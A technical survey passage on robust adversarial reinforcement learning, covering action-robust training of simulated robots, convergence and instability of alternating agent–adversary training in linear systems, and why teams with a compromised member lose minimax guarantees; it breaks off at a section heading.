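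### Tests on simulated robots

Tessler and colleagues tried both versions on MuJoCo robots. They used an adapted form of DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, to train one neural network for the agent and another for the adversary. DDPG learns only deterministic policies, so in the noisy version it may be unable to learn the best policy.

Tessler and colleagues tuned the settings on Hopper by testing trained policies, with no adversary present, on body masses not used in training. They then used the same settings for the other robots. On most of these, both versions beat ordinary DDPG with and without disturbance. This agrees with the RARL experiments, where adversarial training did not reduce average performance. The exception was InvertedPendulum, where the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary DDPG. They suggest that the settings tuned on Hopper may not have suited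 InvertedPendulum, or that the adversary was too strong for a balancing task.

One further experiment helps explain the gains. The adversary took part in the learning updates but never acted while the robot was collecting experience. The noisy version kept nearly all its benefit, so most of that benefit came from the altered learning rule, while the probabilistic version needed both the altered rule and practice under attack.

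The other experiment gave the adversary more updates than the agent, where normally the agent had more. In theory, this should not change the result in the probabilistic version, since the max-min and min-max values are equal, but performance dropped. This may be because the agent received fewer updates in total, or the pair may have settled too early on a poor solution.

### How much experience the probabilistic version needs

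Tessler and colleagues' exact algorithm requires known rewards and transition probabilities. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) removes that requirement for problems with finitely many states and actions. Its algorithm, ARRLC, keeps a high and a low estimate of each action's value. The agent follows the high estimate, which leads it to explore promising actions, and the simulated adversary follows the low one. The gap between the estimates limits how much worse the current policy can be than the best one.

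With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, ARRLC finds a policy within a small error ε of the best after roughly

S · A · H³ / ε²

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many episodes. No algorithm can do fundamentally better, because the same lower limit applies to ordinary reinforcement learning, which is the case α = 0. So in these terms, learning to withstand occasional replaced actions costs no more experience than learning without an adversary.

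Algorithms for general zero-sum Markov games can also solve the problem, but with weaker guarantees. Liu and colleagues cite one that needs about S · A · B · H³ / ε² episodes, where B is the number of adversary actions. Here the agent and the adversary choose from the same actions, so with ten actions the general bound is ten times as large.

### A compromised teammate as a replaced part of the joint action

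Suppose teammate i is compromised and the team plans the joint action (a₁, …, aₙ). The environment receives that joint action with aᵢ replaced by the adversary's choice b. Li and colleagues cite Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic model as an inspiration for their own, and the formulas are similar. In Tessler and colleagues' model, an action comes from the agent with probability 1 − α and from the adversary with probability α. In Li and colleagues' model, each teammate's action comes from its own policy with probability 1 − θᵢ and from the adversary with probability θᵢ, where θᵢ is 1 for a compromised teammate and 0 for a loyal one.

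The resemblance hides a difference in the reward. A single agent and its adversary never act in the same step, but loyal teammates and a compromised one always do, and the shared reward depends on all their actions together. Imagine a courier robot and a guard robot in a building with two corridors. The guard has to park in one corridor, and the courier gets through only if it takes the other. If an adversary controls the guard, the team's reward is:

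| | Guard parks on the left | Guard parks on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Courier goes left** | 0 | 1 |
| **Courier goes right** | 1 | 0 |

A courier that chooses its corridor by coin toss gets through half the time, but one that always takes the same corridor can't guarantee getting through at all. The theorem that a deterministic policy is enough therefore doesn't hold for a compromised teammate, even when the loyal side is one robot that knows who the traitor is. In this respect a compromised teammate is more like the noisy version, where a single reward also depends on both choices together.

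The theorem still fails when the adversary attacks only occasionally. Suppose the adversary takes over the guard with probability 0.1 at each step. If the plan is always "courier left, guard right", the team succeeds 90% of the time. If a shared random signal switches the plan between left and right, and the adversary cannot see the signal, the team succeeds 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of the time. Such a signal is hard to keep secret from an adversary that controls a member of the team. The theorem does hold for a centrally controlled team if the adversary always replaces the whole joint action at once, but that case models a fault in the central controller rather than a traitor.

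Other results require only that the game have two players with opposite rewards. These results carry over when the loyal teammates know who is compromised, see the full state and share randomness, because the loyal teammates then count as one player. The table compares the two cases.

| | Single agent whose action the adversary sometimes replaces | Known traitor, loyal teammates acting as one player |
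|---|---|---|
| **Max-min equals min-max** | Yes, even without randomising | Yes, if both sides may randomise |
| **A deterministic policy is always enough** | Yes | No |
| **Adversary's update** | Find the most damaging action | Solve a small game in each state |
| **Error factor per round** | 1 − η + γη | 1 − η + γη |
| **Episodes needed, roughly** | S · A · H³ / ε² | S · A · B · H³ / ε² |

The error factor stays the same because Tessler and colleagues prove it for zero-sum Markov games in general before applying it to their own. In these bounds, a centrally controlled team with a known traitor needs no more episodes than a fully loyal team of the same size. For example, if one member of a team of four is compromised and each member has five actions, the three loyal members have A = 5³ = 125 joint actions and the traitor has B = 5. A · B is then 625, the same as the number of joint actions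 for a fully loyal team of four.

### Replacement for a whole episode

The second difference is timing. In the probabilistic version, a new random draw at every step determines whether the adversary acts. In Li and colleagues' model, the attacker chooses whom to compromise at the start of an episode and cannot change this until the episode ends.

With α = 0.1, the adversary replaces about ten actions in a 100-step episode, scattered throughout, and only about one episode in 38,000 has no replacements. The chance that the adversary controls any ten given steps in a row is one in ten billion. If a teammate instead has a 10% chance of being compromised for the whole episode, the adversary still replaces ten of its actions per episode on average, but nine episodes in ten have no replacements, and in the tenth the adversary controls every step. Training against scattered replacements gives a team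 practice at recovering from isolated mistakes but almost none at working with a member who is hostile throughout, so there is little reason to expect the skill it builds to transfer to a compromised teammate. This is an inference from the probabilities, not an experimental result.

Timing also affects what loyal teammates can learn. If chance determines independently at each step whether an attack occurs, past attacks give no information about the next one, and a policy that looks only at the current state is enough. But when the same teammate remains a traitor, its past actions are evidence, so a good policy for the loyal teammates may depend on what they have seen so far.

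A fixed but unknown traitor also makes the set of possible worlds non-rectangular, like the unknown load on the delivery robot. Suppose two robots carry a parcel in relay, each leg earns 5 points, and a compromised robot ruins its own leg. With one traitor, the team earns 5 points instead of 10, whichever robot is compromised. But computing the worst case step by step allows the traitor to be the first robot on the first leg and the second robot on the second, which leaves the team with nothing. A standard robust MDP method applied to a team therefore guards against a traitor whose identity can change between steps. This gives a valid lower bound on what the team can earn, but possibly a very pessimistic one.

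### The worst attack is still an ordinary learning problem

One part of the single-agent theory holds without the special conditions. Li and colleagues prove that a worst-case adversary exists for any fixed policies of the loyal teammates, even though those teammates see only part of the state, act separately and do not know who is compromised.

The worst attack is a best response to those fixed policies, so a lone traitor faces a single-agent problem. If the traitor sees only part of the state, this problem is a partially observable MDP. Several traitors together face a Dec-POMDP. Both models have an optimal policy that is deterministic, so a deterministic worst attack exists in each case, though the loyal side may need to randomise.

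A designer can therefore freeze a trained team's policies and train an attacker against them, as in the earlier tests of single agents. Since the attacker may choose whom to compromise, a full test needs a separate attacker for each member. A team of ten with up to one traitor requires ten training runs. With exactly three traitors, there are 120 groups to test, and the attackers in each group have to learn to work together.

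Training may not find the worst attack, even though one exists, because partial observation leaves even a lone traitor with a vast number of policies to search. If training finds a weaker attack, the team looks more robust than it is. A team's score against a trained attacker is therefore an upper limit on its true worst-case score.

The result also does not hold when the roles are reversed. If the attacker's policy is fixed instead, several loyal teammates with partial observations still face a Dec-POMDP, not a single-agent problem.

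## When alternating training converges and when it destabilises

Training an attacker against a frozen team is a single learning problem, but RARL trains both sides in turn, and neither Shapley's theorem nor the experiments on simulated robots show that this alternation converges. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question on linear systems, where best responses can be calculated exactly. They found that RARL's alternation can turn a stable controller into an unstable one, and proved that a modified version converges.

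### A linear system with a priced adversary

The state x, such as a robot's deviation from its intended position and speed, changes at each step according to

x′ = Ax + Bu + Cw

Here u is the protagonist's action, w is the adversary's, and the matrices A, B and C describe how the state and the two actions affect the next state. At each step the protagonist pays

xᵀQx + uᵀRu u − wᵀRw w

and the adversary receives the same amount. The first term penalises deviation and the second penalises the protagonist's effort. In the third, Rw is the adversary's price for disturbance, like the penalty on force in Morimoto and Doya's system. Since the game is zero-sum, whatever the adversary pays counts as a saving for the protagonist. The protagonist minimises the total over an endless run, without discounting.

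Under standard assumptions, this game has an equilibrium in linear policies, u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so training only has to adjust the gains K and L. Each step then multiplies the state by A − BK − CL. With a single state variable, the system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues also note that any pair of gains at which both players' gradients are zero is a Nash equilibrium. Training therefore can't settle on a poor local optimum, and it can fail only by leaving the stable region.

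The worked example has one state variable, x, with A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = Ru = 1 and Rw = 2.0736. Without input from either player, x grows by a factor of 2.7 at every step. At the equilibrium, K = −5.4957 and L = 0.8834, and x shrinks to about 36% of its previous value at every step.

### A stable start that the adversary breaks

A natural starting point is a controller that stabilises the system without an adversary, such as K = −4.6, which gives A − BK = 2.7 − 2.07 = 0.63. Zhang and colleagues held this controller fixed and trained the adversary from L = 0, and the system became unstable. Overshooting was not the cause, because the step size was only 10⁻¹⁰.

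The total cost shows what went wrong. Starting from x = 1, it is (1 + K² − Rw L²) / (1 − (0.63 + 0.15L)²), which gives:

| Adversary's gain L | Factor per step | Protagonist's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.63 | 37 |
| **1** | 0.78 | 51 |
| **2** | 0.93 | 103 |
| **2.4** | 0.99 | 513 |

As L approaches 2.47, the factor approaches 1 and the cost grows without limit. The adversary has no best response here, because pushing slightly harder always increases the cost.

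The same reasoning gives a test for any K. To bring the system to the edge of instability, the adversary needs a gain of size (1 − |A − BK|) / |C|. At the edge, the protagonist pays (Q + Ru K²)x² per step and the adversary pays Rw L²x². If the protagonist's payment is larger, the adversary profits without limit. It is smaller exactly when

(|C| / √Rw) · √(Q + Ru K²) / (1 − |A − BK|) < 1

The left-hand side is the H∞ norm of this one-variable system, which is the most the controlled system can amplify a disturbance when the output is weighted by its cost and the disturbance by its penalty. The robust stability condition requires a controller to keep the system stable both without a disturbance and under the worst one. Zhang and colleagues show that, for linear systems of any size, K meets this condition exactly when it stabilises the system without a disturbance and keeps the H∞ norm below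 1.

| K | A − BK | Norm | Robustly stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−4.6** | 0.63 | 1.33 | No |
| **−6.6** | −0.27 | 0.95 | Yes |
| **−5.4957 (equilibrium)** | 0.23 | 0.75 | Yes |

By this formula, the undisturbed system is stable for K between about −8.22 and −3.78, but robustly stable only for K between about −6.66 and −4.95. More than half of the controllers that pass an ordinary test would fail once the adversary started learning.

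### A robust start that best responses break

K = −6.6 meets the condition, so the adversary has a best response, L = −2.5606. Zhang and colleagues let the adversary reach it, then froze the adversary and trained the protagonist. The system became unstable again, even with tiny steps.

This time the protagonist is responsible. The frozen adversary still pushes in proportion to x, and the penalty on its pushes is subtracted from the protagonist's cost. With L = −2.5606, that penalty is 13.6x² per step, so the protagonist's net cost per step is about (K² − 12.6)x². This is negative when K is closer to zero than about −3.55, and larger deviations then reduce the protagonist's cost further.

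| Protagonist's gain K | Factor per step | Protagonist's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| **−6.6** | −0.65 | 54 |
| **−5** | 0.07 | 12 |
| **−3.5** | 0.74 | −0.8 |
| **−3** | 0.97 | −54 |

The total falls without limit as K approaches −2.92, where the system becomes unstable. The protagonist has learned to exploit one particular opponent. At K = −3, the system is stable only because the frozen adversary's pushes happen to help. Without them, x would grow by 35% per step.

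Pinto and colleagues capped the adversary's force instead of penalising it. Their protagonist received no reward for the adversary's use of force, and their adversary could not push ever harder as the deviation grew. Neither runaway can happen in quite this form in the original RARL, which may help explain why it trained successfully on all five tasks. This is an inference from the two sets of rules, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it. Training under a cap can still go wrong. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RARL's dynamics as often unstable and replaces the protagonist's update with one that keeps successive policies close together. This made training steadier, although the assumptions behind the method's convergence theory may not hold for the problems in the paper.

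### The double loop

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to make the turns very unequal:

1. Start from a robustly stable K.
2. Train the adversary from L = 0 until it reaches its best response to K.
3. Move K by one small step against that adversary.
4. Go back to step 2.

The protagonist's policy never changes much against an outdated opponent. Both players use the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient according to how the state variables vary during a run.

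Zhang and colleagues prove that if the steps in this loop are small enough, every K along the way is robustly stable, so the system is safe during training as well as after it. They also prove that K converges to its equilibrium value at a rate of O(1/N), where N is the number of protagonist updates, so halving the bound on the error takes about twice as many updates. The adversary's inner training converges faster, with its error shrinking by a constant factor per update.

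In the example, taking the largest step that preserves robust stability each time moves K from −6.6 to −5.78, then −5.52, then −5.50. The norm is lowest at K = −6, where it is 0.63, so the equilibrium is not the most robust point by that measure. Amplification is slightly higher at the equilibrium, but less effort is needed.

The proof assumes linear dynamics, a fully observed state, exact gradients and an adversary that finishes training every time. Other work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* proves convergence for a similar nested method that learns from experience without knowing A, B or C. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) also has one player lead and the other respond, and reports much faster, quadratic convergence when the leader uses approximate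 second-derivative information.

In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that the adversary often did not need to finish training on each turn. Giving each player one update per turn worked well from robustly stable starts, and updating both at once usually did too. But training sometimes failed, even from a robustly stable start, when the adversary got several updates per turn. Adding a few adversary updates is therefore not always safer, and the proof covers only the extreme case where the adversary finishes training on each turn.

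### Repairing a bad start

The guarantee holds only if the initial K is robustly stable, but a designer may have one that is merely stable. Zhang and colleagues make such a K robustly stable by lowering the norm directly. They nudge each entry of K up and down, measure how the norm changes, and move K in the direction that reduces it. Once the norm is below 1, RARL can begin.

The scalar formula implies that, with the paper's step size of 0.007, moving K from −4.6 into the robustly stable range takes roughly 55 such steps. After this repair, RARL with one update per player per turn converged quickly to the equilibrium. The repair method also made training succeed in a larger example where it had failed.

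The paper leaves to future work a proof that the repair always works. The repair also requires a way to compute the norm or estimate it from data. In the paper's NeurIPS 2020 reviews, one referee asked why a designer who knows the system's matrices would not simply use classical robust control, which is a fair objection for a small linear system. The analysis is mostly useful as a diagnosis. It shows that alternating updates can fail even with exact gradients and no neural networks, so better data or larger networks would not by themselves fix the problem.

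### Two learning speeds in finite games

Training can cycle even in a game with finitely many states and actions, where there is no unstable region for the policies to enter. In the bracing game, if the robot braces left too often, the adversary learns to push from the right. The robot then shifts to bracing right, the adversary switches to pushing from the left, and the cycle repeats. If both learn at the same speed, their policies can circle the 50–50 equilibrium indefinitely.

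In a one-step game, averaging the policies over the whole cycle solves this. The averaging argument fails in a Markov game because the return is no longer convex in one player's policy and concave in the other's. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that unequal learning speeds work instead. One player takes much smaller steps, so the other stays close to a best response throughout. This approximates the double loop, but both players learn all the time. The protagonist should be the slower player if the goal is a robust policy.

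Neither player needs to see the other's actions. The proof does need several conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and both players see the state.
- At every step there is some chance that the game ends.
- The starting distribution covers the states that matter. No state may be vastly more common under best-response play than at the start.
- Both players keep trying random actions some of the time.
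- The players agree in advance who is slow.

The number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game and with 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. But the protagonist's step size is proportional to ε^10.5 and the adversary's to ε⁶. Leaving out constants, an error of 0.1 means that the protagonist learns about 30,000 times more slowly than the adversary. This is impractical for training a robot, though Daskalakis and colleagues say their rates can almost certainly be improved.

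The guarantee also covers only the slow player, and only on average over its training. A policy picked at random from the run is close to optimal in expectation, but the final one might not be. Daskalakis and colleagues left convergence of the final policies as an open problem. According to *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026), a 2023 result established such convergence for two players who learn independently from a single run of play. The 2026 paper develops a new algorithm for players who cannot see each other's actions. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) uses the nested approach to find an approximate equilibrium for both players in a broader class of games. Its general bound on the number of iterations grows as 1/ε^5.5, where ε is the error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 45.

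*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that the choice of learning speeds also changes which game the players are solving. If the adversary trains to convergence before each protagonist update, the protagonist is a leader who commits first, and the solution is the max-min policy. If both learn at the same rate, the game is simultaneous. According to the paper, the two games have different solutions, although by Shapley's theorem their values are equal in finite zero-sum games where both sides may randomise. The distinction matters when the policies are deterministic or come from a restricted family, such as those a neural network can represent.

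In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) give a two-speed result for an agent whose partner has been partly or fully hijacked by an attacker. At each step the partner follows its original policy with probability 1 − ε and the attacker's with probability ε, which can be as high as 1. The two agents may have been cooperating beforehand, but the attack makes the game zero-sum.

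Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues show that ordinary adversarial training may not converge in this setting, whether the players learn alternately or at the same time. They prove that training reaches the most robust policy in polynomial time if the protagonist learns slowly and the attacker learns fast. The proof applies to a team of two with a known traitor, but not to a team with several loyal members who choose separately, because the loyal side is then no longer one player. In experiments on a small version of poker and simulated sumo wrestling, training at two speeds was steadier and produced policies that were harder to exploit. Both games are competitive, and the experiments did not include a cooperative task.

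### Noise and a responsive critic for neural networks

None of these proofs hold for neural networks, which RARL uses as its policies. Two methods borrow ideas from the theory but have weaker guarantees.

Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, add random noise to each of both players' updates, a technique called Langevin dynamics. They motivate it with a game in which the protagonist picks a number θ, the adversary picks a number ω, and the protagonist receives θ²ω² − θω. At the equilibrium, (0, 0), the protagonist receives 0. But both gradients also vanish wherever θω = 0.5, where the protagonist receives −0.25.

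If both players start at 1 and follow their gradients in very small steps, they end at about (1.37, 0.37), which is on that curve, and stay there. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the players end on the curve and stay there from every start with θω above 0.5. With noise, θω drifts back down on average. At a step size of 0.1, it falls by about 0.014 over two updates from (1.37, 0.37). Their theorem shows that noise moves the players off the curve, but not that they reach the equilibrium, and it covers only this game and its mirror image.

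The evidence for robots is experimental. Kamalaruban and colleagues trained on eight MuJoCo tasks in Tessler and colleagues' noisy game, with the adversary's share of each action set to 0.1, and tested on changed masses and friction. Over five seeds, the noisy updates beat two standard optimisers and succeeded on the inverted pendulum, where Tessler and colleagues had struggled. Policies trained with noisy updates and no adversary were about as robust as, or more robust than, those trained against an adversary without noise. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the noise rather than from solving the game better. The same method scored below RARL on all four tasks in Wu and colleagues' comparison, so the benefit does not appear everywhere.

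*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes the critic, a third learner that the other analyses leave out. Many RARL implementations train a critic, and both players use its estimates to update. *MAGICS* treats training as a Stackelberg game in which the critic leads and the players follow, so the critic's update accounts for how both players will react to it. The adversary learns faster than the protagonist, and the critic learns slowest.

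They prove that all three converge if training starts close enough to a strict local equilibrium, the functions are smooth, the noise in the gradients averages out, the learning rates decline suitably, and the adversary's speed advantage exceeds some threshold. In practice, a designer doesn't know the threshold or whether training starts close enough to an equilibrium.

Their tests help separate the effect of unequal speeds from that of the critic's extra calculation. When protagonists had to balance a pendulum against the adversary that MAGICS had trained, the MAGICS protagonist won 78.8% of its games. A protagonist trained with an ordinary critic won 59.6% with equal speeds and only 36.4% with unequal speeds. On the simulated cheetah, unequal speeds alone also did slightly worse than equal ones with the same learning algorithm, but better with a different one. For neural networks, then,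 experiments do not show that a faster adversary helps by itself. The critic's extra calculation helped more consistently, though in the versions that Wang and colleagues recommend, each gradient step took between 1.8 and 5.5 times as much computation.

### A linear team with a known traitor

Zhang and colleagues' theorem is about a single protagonist, but a short derivation carries it to a team. They do not state this result themselves. Suppose that members 1 to m are loyal, everyone knows which other member is compromised, and each loyal member sees the full state and acts by uᵢ = −Kᵢx. The system is

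x′ = Ax + B₁u₁ + … + Bₘuₘ + Cw

where C now describes what the traitor's actions do. Put the matrices B₁ to Bₘ side by side and call the result B. Stack the gains K₁ to Kₘ and call the result K. This is the original model, with each member's gain forming some of the rows of K.

The learning step also divides between the members. With J(K, L) as the total cost, the natural gradient step changes K by

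−η ∇ₖJ(K, L) Σ⁻¹

where η is the step size and Σ records how the state variables vary together during a run. Because Σ⁻¹ multiplies from the right, it mixes columns and leaves rows separate. Member i's rows therefore depend only on the gradient for that member's own gain. If all loyal members step at the same moment with the same η, their separate steps add up to exactly the joint step. The double loop's guarantees then apply to the team unchanged.

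For example, suppose we split the earlier single controller between two loyal members with B₁ = −0.27 and B₂ = −0.36. At equilibrium their gains are −3.30 and −4.40, which together have the same effect as the single gain K = −5.4957. If they start at −3.96 and −5.28, equivalent to K = −6.6, one joint step takes them to −3.47 and −4.63.

The members do have to agree on the step size, because the safe limit depends on the whole team's B. A member who calculates the limit from its own Bᵢ will set it too high. In the example, the first member's limit would be 2.6 times too large and the second's 1.5 times. The faster Gauss–Newton update, which Zhang and colleagues mention as an alternative, also multiplies the gradient from the left. This mixes the members' rows, so they would have to exchange information to use it.

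For a team, the robust stability condition means that the loyal members must be able to stabilise the system without the traitor's help, and with enough margin to withstand its sabotage. If only the traitor can control some unstable motion, such as that of one corner of a load that four robots are carrying, no safe starting point exists.

### What the traitor pays

The derivation relies on Rw, the penalty on the adversary's actions. RARL's designer can set any convenient penalty for an imaginary adversary, but a real traitor may face no penalty. In the example, the norm is lowest at K = −6, where it is below 1 only if Rw exceeds about 0.83. If Rw is lower than that, no controller meets the condition and the theorem does not apply.

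A penalty on the adversary's effort can still stand in for a physical limit. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) considers an adversary with limited average power and first solves a version that penalises power instead of capping it. A traitor whose motors have a maximum force could be treated in a similar way, with Rw chosen to match that maximum. The team's guarantee would then depend on how accurately the designer had estimated the maximum.

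*Game-Theoretic Learning-Based Mitigation of Insider Threats* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models a two-member linear team whose second member secretly pursues its own goal. This insider is penalised for effort and for "disciplinary risk", which grows with the square of its departure from the expected behaviour. One example is a driver who pretends to make room for another car and then speeds up to cause a collision and claim the insurance. The loyal member estimates the insider's strategy from how the state changes, and in the limit it acts as well as if it had known the insider's goal from the start. However, the insider responds to the team's normal policy and does not learn to counter the new one, so the result is little evidence about a traitor who keeps adapting.

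An insider with a private goal also makes the game no longer zero-sum, so convergence is harder. Mazumdar and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, built many linear games in which the players' goals are not exactly opposed and gradient learning avoids the equilibrium, however close it starts. In their simulations the players cycled, and averaging over a cycle did not give the equilibrium either. The team theorem therefore holds for an insider who wants only to hurt the team, but may fail for one who also wants something else.

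### When teammates see only part of the state

If a loyal member cannot observe some state variables, the matching entries of its gain must be zero. The natural gradient step would generally make them nonzero, so the derivation no longer works. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, a continuous path through stable controllers connects any two robustly stable ones, but forcing the entries back to zero can break that connection. *On Topological and Metrical Properties of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (2019) shows that under such restrictions the stable controllers can form at least 2^(n/2) disconnected pieces when the number of state variables n is even, or at least 1,024 for 20 variables. Gradient training that takes small steps and keeps the system stable cannot cross from one piece to another, so it may never reach the best controller.

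Members could use their past observations to estimate what they cannot see, but then each side also has to estimate what the other believes. Guan, Shames and Summers (2025) studied this problem in *Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games*, for two opponents with different partial views in a linear game. Every round of best responses adds another layer of beliefs about beliefs, so the controllers keep growing. In their numerical experiments, the value of the game still settled after a few rounds because the deeper layers had almost no effect. That gives some hope for teams with partial views, but the evidence is experimental rather than a proof, and it covers one decision-maker on each side rather than several loyal teammates.

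## Why independent teammates lose the minimax guarantee

Even if the loyal teammates know who is compromised, see the full state and train perfectly, they may be unable to guarantee as much as a single player who controlled all of them. This is because each teammate randomises independently, so they cannot correlate their random choices as a single player could.

### Three members and a traitor

Three team members each pick 0 or 1 at the same time. The team scores 1 if members 1 and 2 pick the same number and member 3 picks the other, and 0 otherwise. When everyone is loyal, they can settle on a plan such as 1, 1, 0 and score 1 every time.

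Now suppose member 3 is compromised and the other two know it. If they always play 1, the traitor also plays 1 and the team scores 0, so they need to be unpredictable. Let member 1 play 1 with probability p and member 2 play 1 with probability q, each independently of the other. If the traitor plays 0, the team scores with probability pq. If the traitor plays 1, the team scores with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The traitor chooses whichever is smaller. The product of the two is

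pq × (1 − p)(1 − q) = p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) ≤ 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16

because x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4. If both probabilities were above 1/4, their product would be above 1/16. The loyal members therefore cannot guarantee more than 1/4, and they achieve it with p = q = 1/2.

A coin that only members 1 and 2 can see doubles this guarantee. They both play 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The traitor matches them half the time whatever it does, so the team is guaranteed 1/2.

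The min-max value assumes that the traitor commits first, playing 1 with probability z. The loyal members then score with probability z if they both play 0, and 1 − z if they both play 1. The better of these replies scores with probability at least 1/2, and exactly 1/2 when z = 1/2. No other reply does better against z = 1/2, because the traitor differs from any agreed choice half the time, so the min-max value is 1/2.

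| How the loyal members randomise | They fix their policies first (max-min) | The traitor fixes its policy first (min-max) |
|---|---|---|
| **Separately** | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **With a shared coin hidden from the traitor** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, proves the same values for a version in which the team wins when all three pennies match.

For a deployed team the max-min value matters more, because an attacker can study the team's policies before acting. Training scores can overstate this value. In a two-player game, the best reply to the adversary's optimal policy scores exactly what the agent can guarantee. In this team game, the best joint reply scores 1/2, twice the most that separate policies can guarantee.

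### Where the two-player proof breaks

The minimax theorem requires that each side can mix its options freely. If a single player can follow policy A or policy B, it can also choose between them by tossing a fair coin, and its expected payoff is the average of the two policies' payoffs. Suppose one player controlled both loyal members, and the traitor tossed a fair coin. "Both play 1" and "both play 0" would each score 1/2, and so would any mixture of them.

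Independent teammates cannot play that mixture. If they average their individual probabilities, they get p = q = 1/2, disagree half the time and score 1/4. The payoff is lower at the midpoint than at either end. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) identifies this loss of concavity as the main difficulty once a side has several players.

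Sion's more general minimax theorem (1958) does not apply here. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) lists its conditions, one of which is that, for any given score, the policies that score at least that much must form a convex set, meaning that every policy between two of them is also in the set. This condition fails against the coin-tossing traitor, because only "both play 1" and "both play 0" score at least 1/2.

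The problem carries over to tasks with many steps, because Shapley's theorem needs the payoff table in each state to have a single value.

### An equilibrium that guarantees nothing

If all three members toss private fair coins, the team scores 1/4 and no member can change that alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. All three playing 1 is also an equilibrium, but the team scores 0. The traitor has no reason to switch because it already has the result it wants, and a loyal member who switches to 0 creates a disagreement, which also scores 0.

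In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, so a designer who reaches one knows that the agent's worst case is as good as it can be. At a team's equilibrium, the value is still what the team's current policies guarantee, because the traitor is already playing a best response, but other policies might guarantee far more. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) uses a relabelled version of this game to prove that the ratio between the values of the best and worst equilibria can be infinite.

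The bad equilibrium in this example is fragile. If member 2 plays 0 even 1% of the time while the traitor keeps playing 1, member 1 does better by playing 0, so some random exploration during training might be enough to escape it. Such exploration won't always be enough. In the earlier example with two doors, both teammates taking the worse door is also an equilibrium. If one of them tries the better door 1% of the time, the other still earns far more by taking the worse door (0.99 against 0.02).

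### The team-maxmin equilibrium

*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) named the best equilibrium for a team the team-maxmin equilibrium. A team-maxmin profile is a set of separate policies, one per loyal member, that maximizes the team's worst-case payoff. The paper proved that for any such profile the adversary has a policy that forms a Nash equilibrium with it, and that these equilibria are exactly the ones with the highest payoff for the team.

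The second result follows because the adversary plays a best response at any equilibrium, so the team receives exactly what its policies guarantee, and by definition no policies guarantee more than a team-maxmin profile does.

The first result takes more work to prove. The proof adds up the effects of each loyal member changing its policy alone, as if no two members ever changed together. In finite games this sum is linear in the members' probabilities, so the minimax theorem applies and gives a policy for the adversary. Iimura extends the result to continuous actions such as forces.

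The last step is to show that the team's original policies are optimal in this artificial game. Suppose some set of changes raised the guaranteed sum. If each member made its change with a small probability ε, the separate gains would be proportional to ε, while the effects of several members changing at once would be at most proportional to ε². For small enough ε, the team's true guarantee would rise, which is impossible because it was already the highest.

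In the three-member game, when the loyal members toss private coins, the score is 1/4 whatever the traitor does. These strategies form an equilibrium only if the traitor tosses a fair coin. If it played 1 with probability 0.6, member 1 could always play 0 and raise the score to 0.3.

As with the two doors, the members could do better by changing together, even against the fair coin. If both switched to 1, they would score 1/2.

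### Why the best guarantee is hard to compute

In the example, the best guarantee is the largest v that satisfies v ≤ pq and v ≤ (1 − p)(1 − q). For a single player, the corresponding constraints are linear, so standard software solves the problem quickly. For a team, the constraints contain products of the members' probabilities, so the problem is not convex and a search can stop at a poor solution.

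*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) describes finding a team-maxmin equilibrium as FNP-hard, so no algorithm can always find one in polynomial time unless P = NP. Finding some equilibrium against a single adversary is easier.

The team's best guarantee is also hard to approximate. Basilico and colleagues report a result by Borgs and colleagues that, when two teammates and one adversary each have m actions, approximating the guarantee to within 3/m² is hard even if every payoff is 0 or 1. For ten actions, 3/m² is 0.03.

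One method can approximate the value to any chosen accuracy by checking a large set of simple policies. With two teammates, ten actions each and a permitted error of 0.1, it has to check more than 2⁸⁷ combinations. In Basilico and colleagues' experiments on one-step games, a general-purpose optimiser with a one-hour limit usually found the exact answer for two teammates with up to 15 actions each. With three or four teammates, it usually did so only when each had five actions.

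One shortcut is to improve one member's strategy at a time while the others stay fixed. Each improvement is a linear problem, and the team's guarantee never falls. But if both loyal members start by always playing 1, neither member alone can raise the guarantee above 0, so the method stops immediately. Basilico and colleagues prove that the method may achieve none of the best guarantee from a deterministic start. From a uniformly random start, it always achieves some fraction of the best guarantee, though that fraction can be small.

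Shared randomness removes the products of probabilities, because the team can choose a probability for each joint action directly. However, this makes the list of actions much longer. Ten teammates with five actions each have 50 individual actions in total, but nearly ten million joint actions.

### How much separate play can cost

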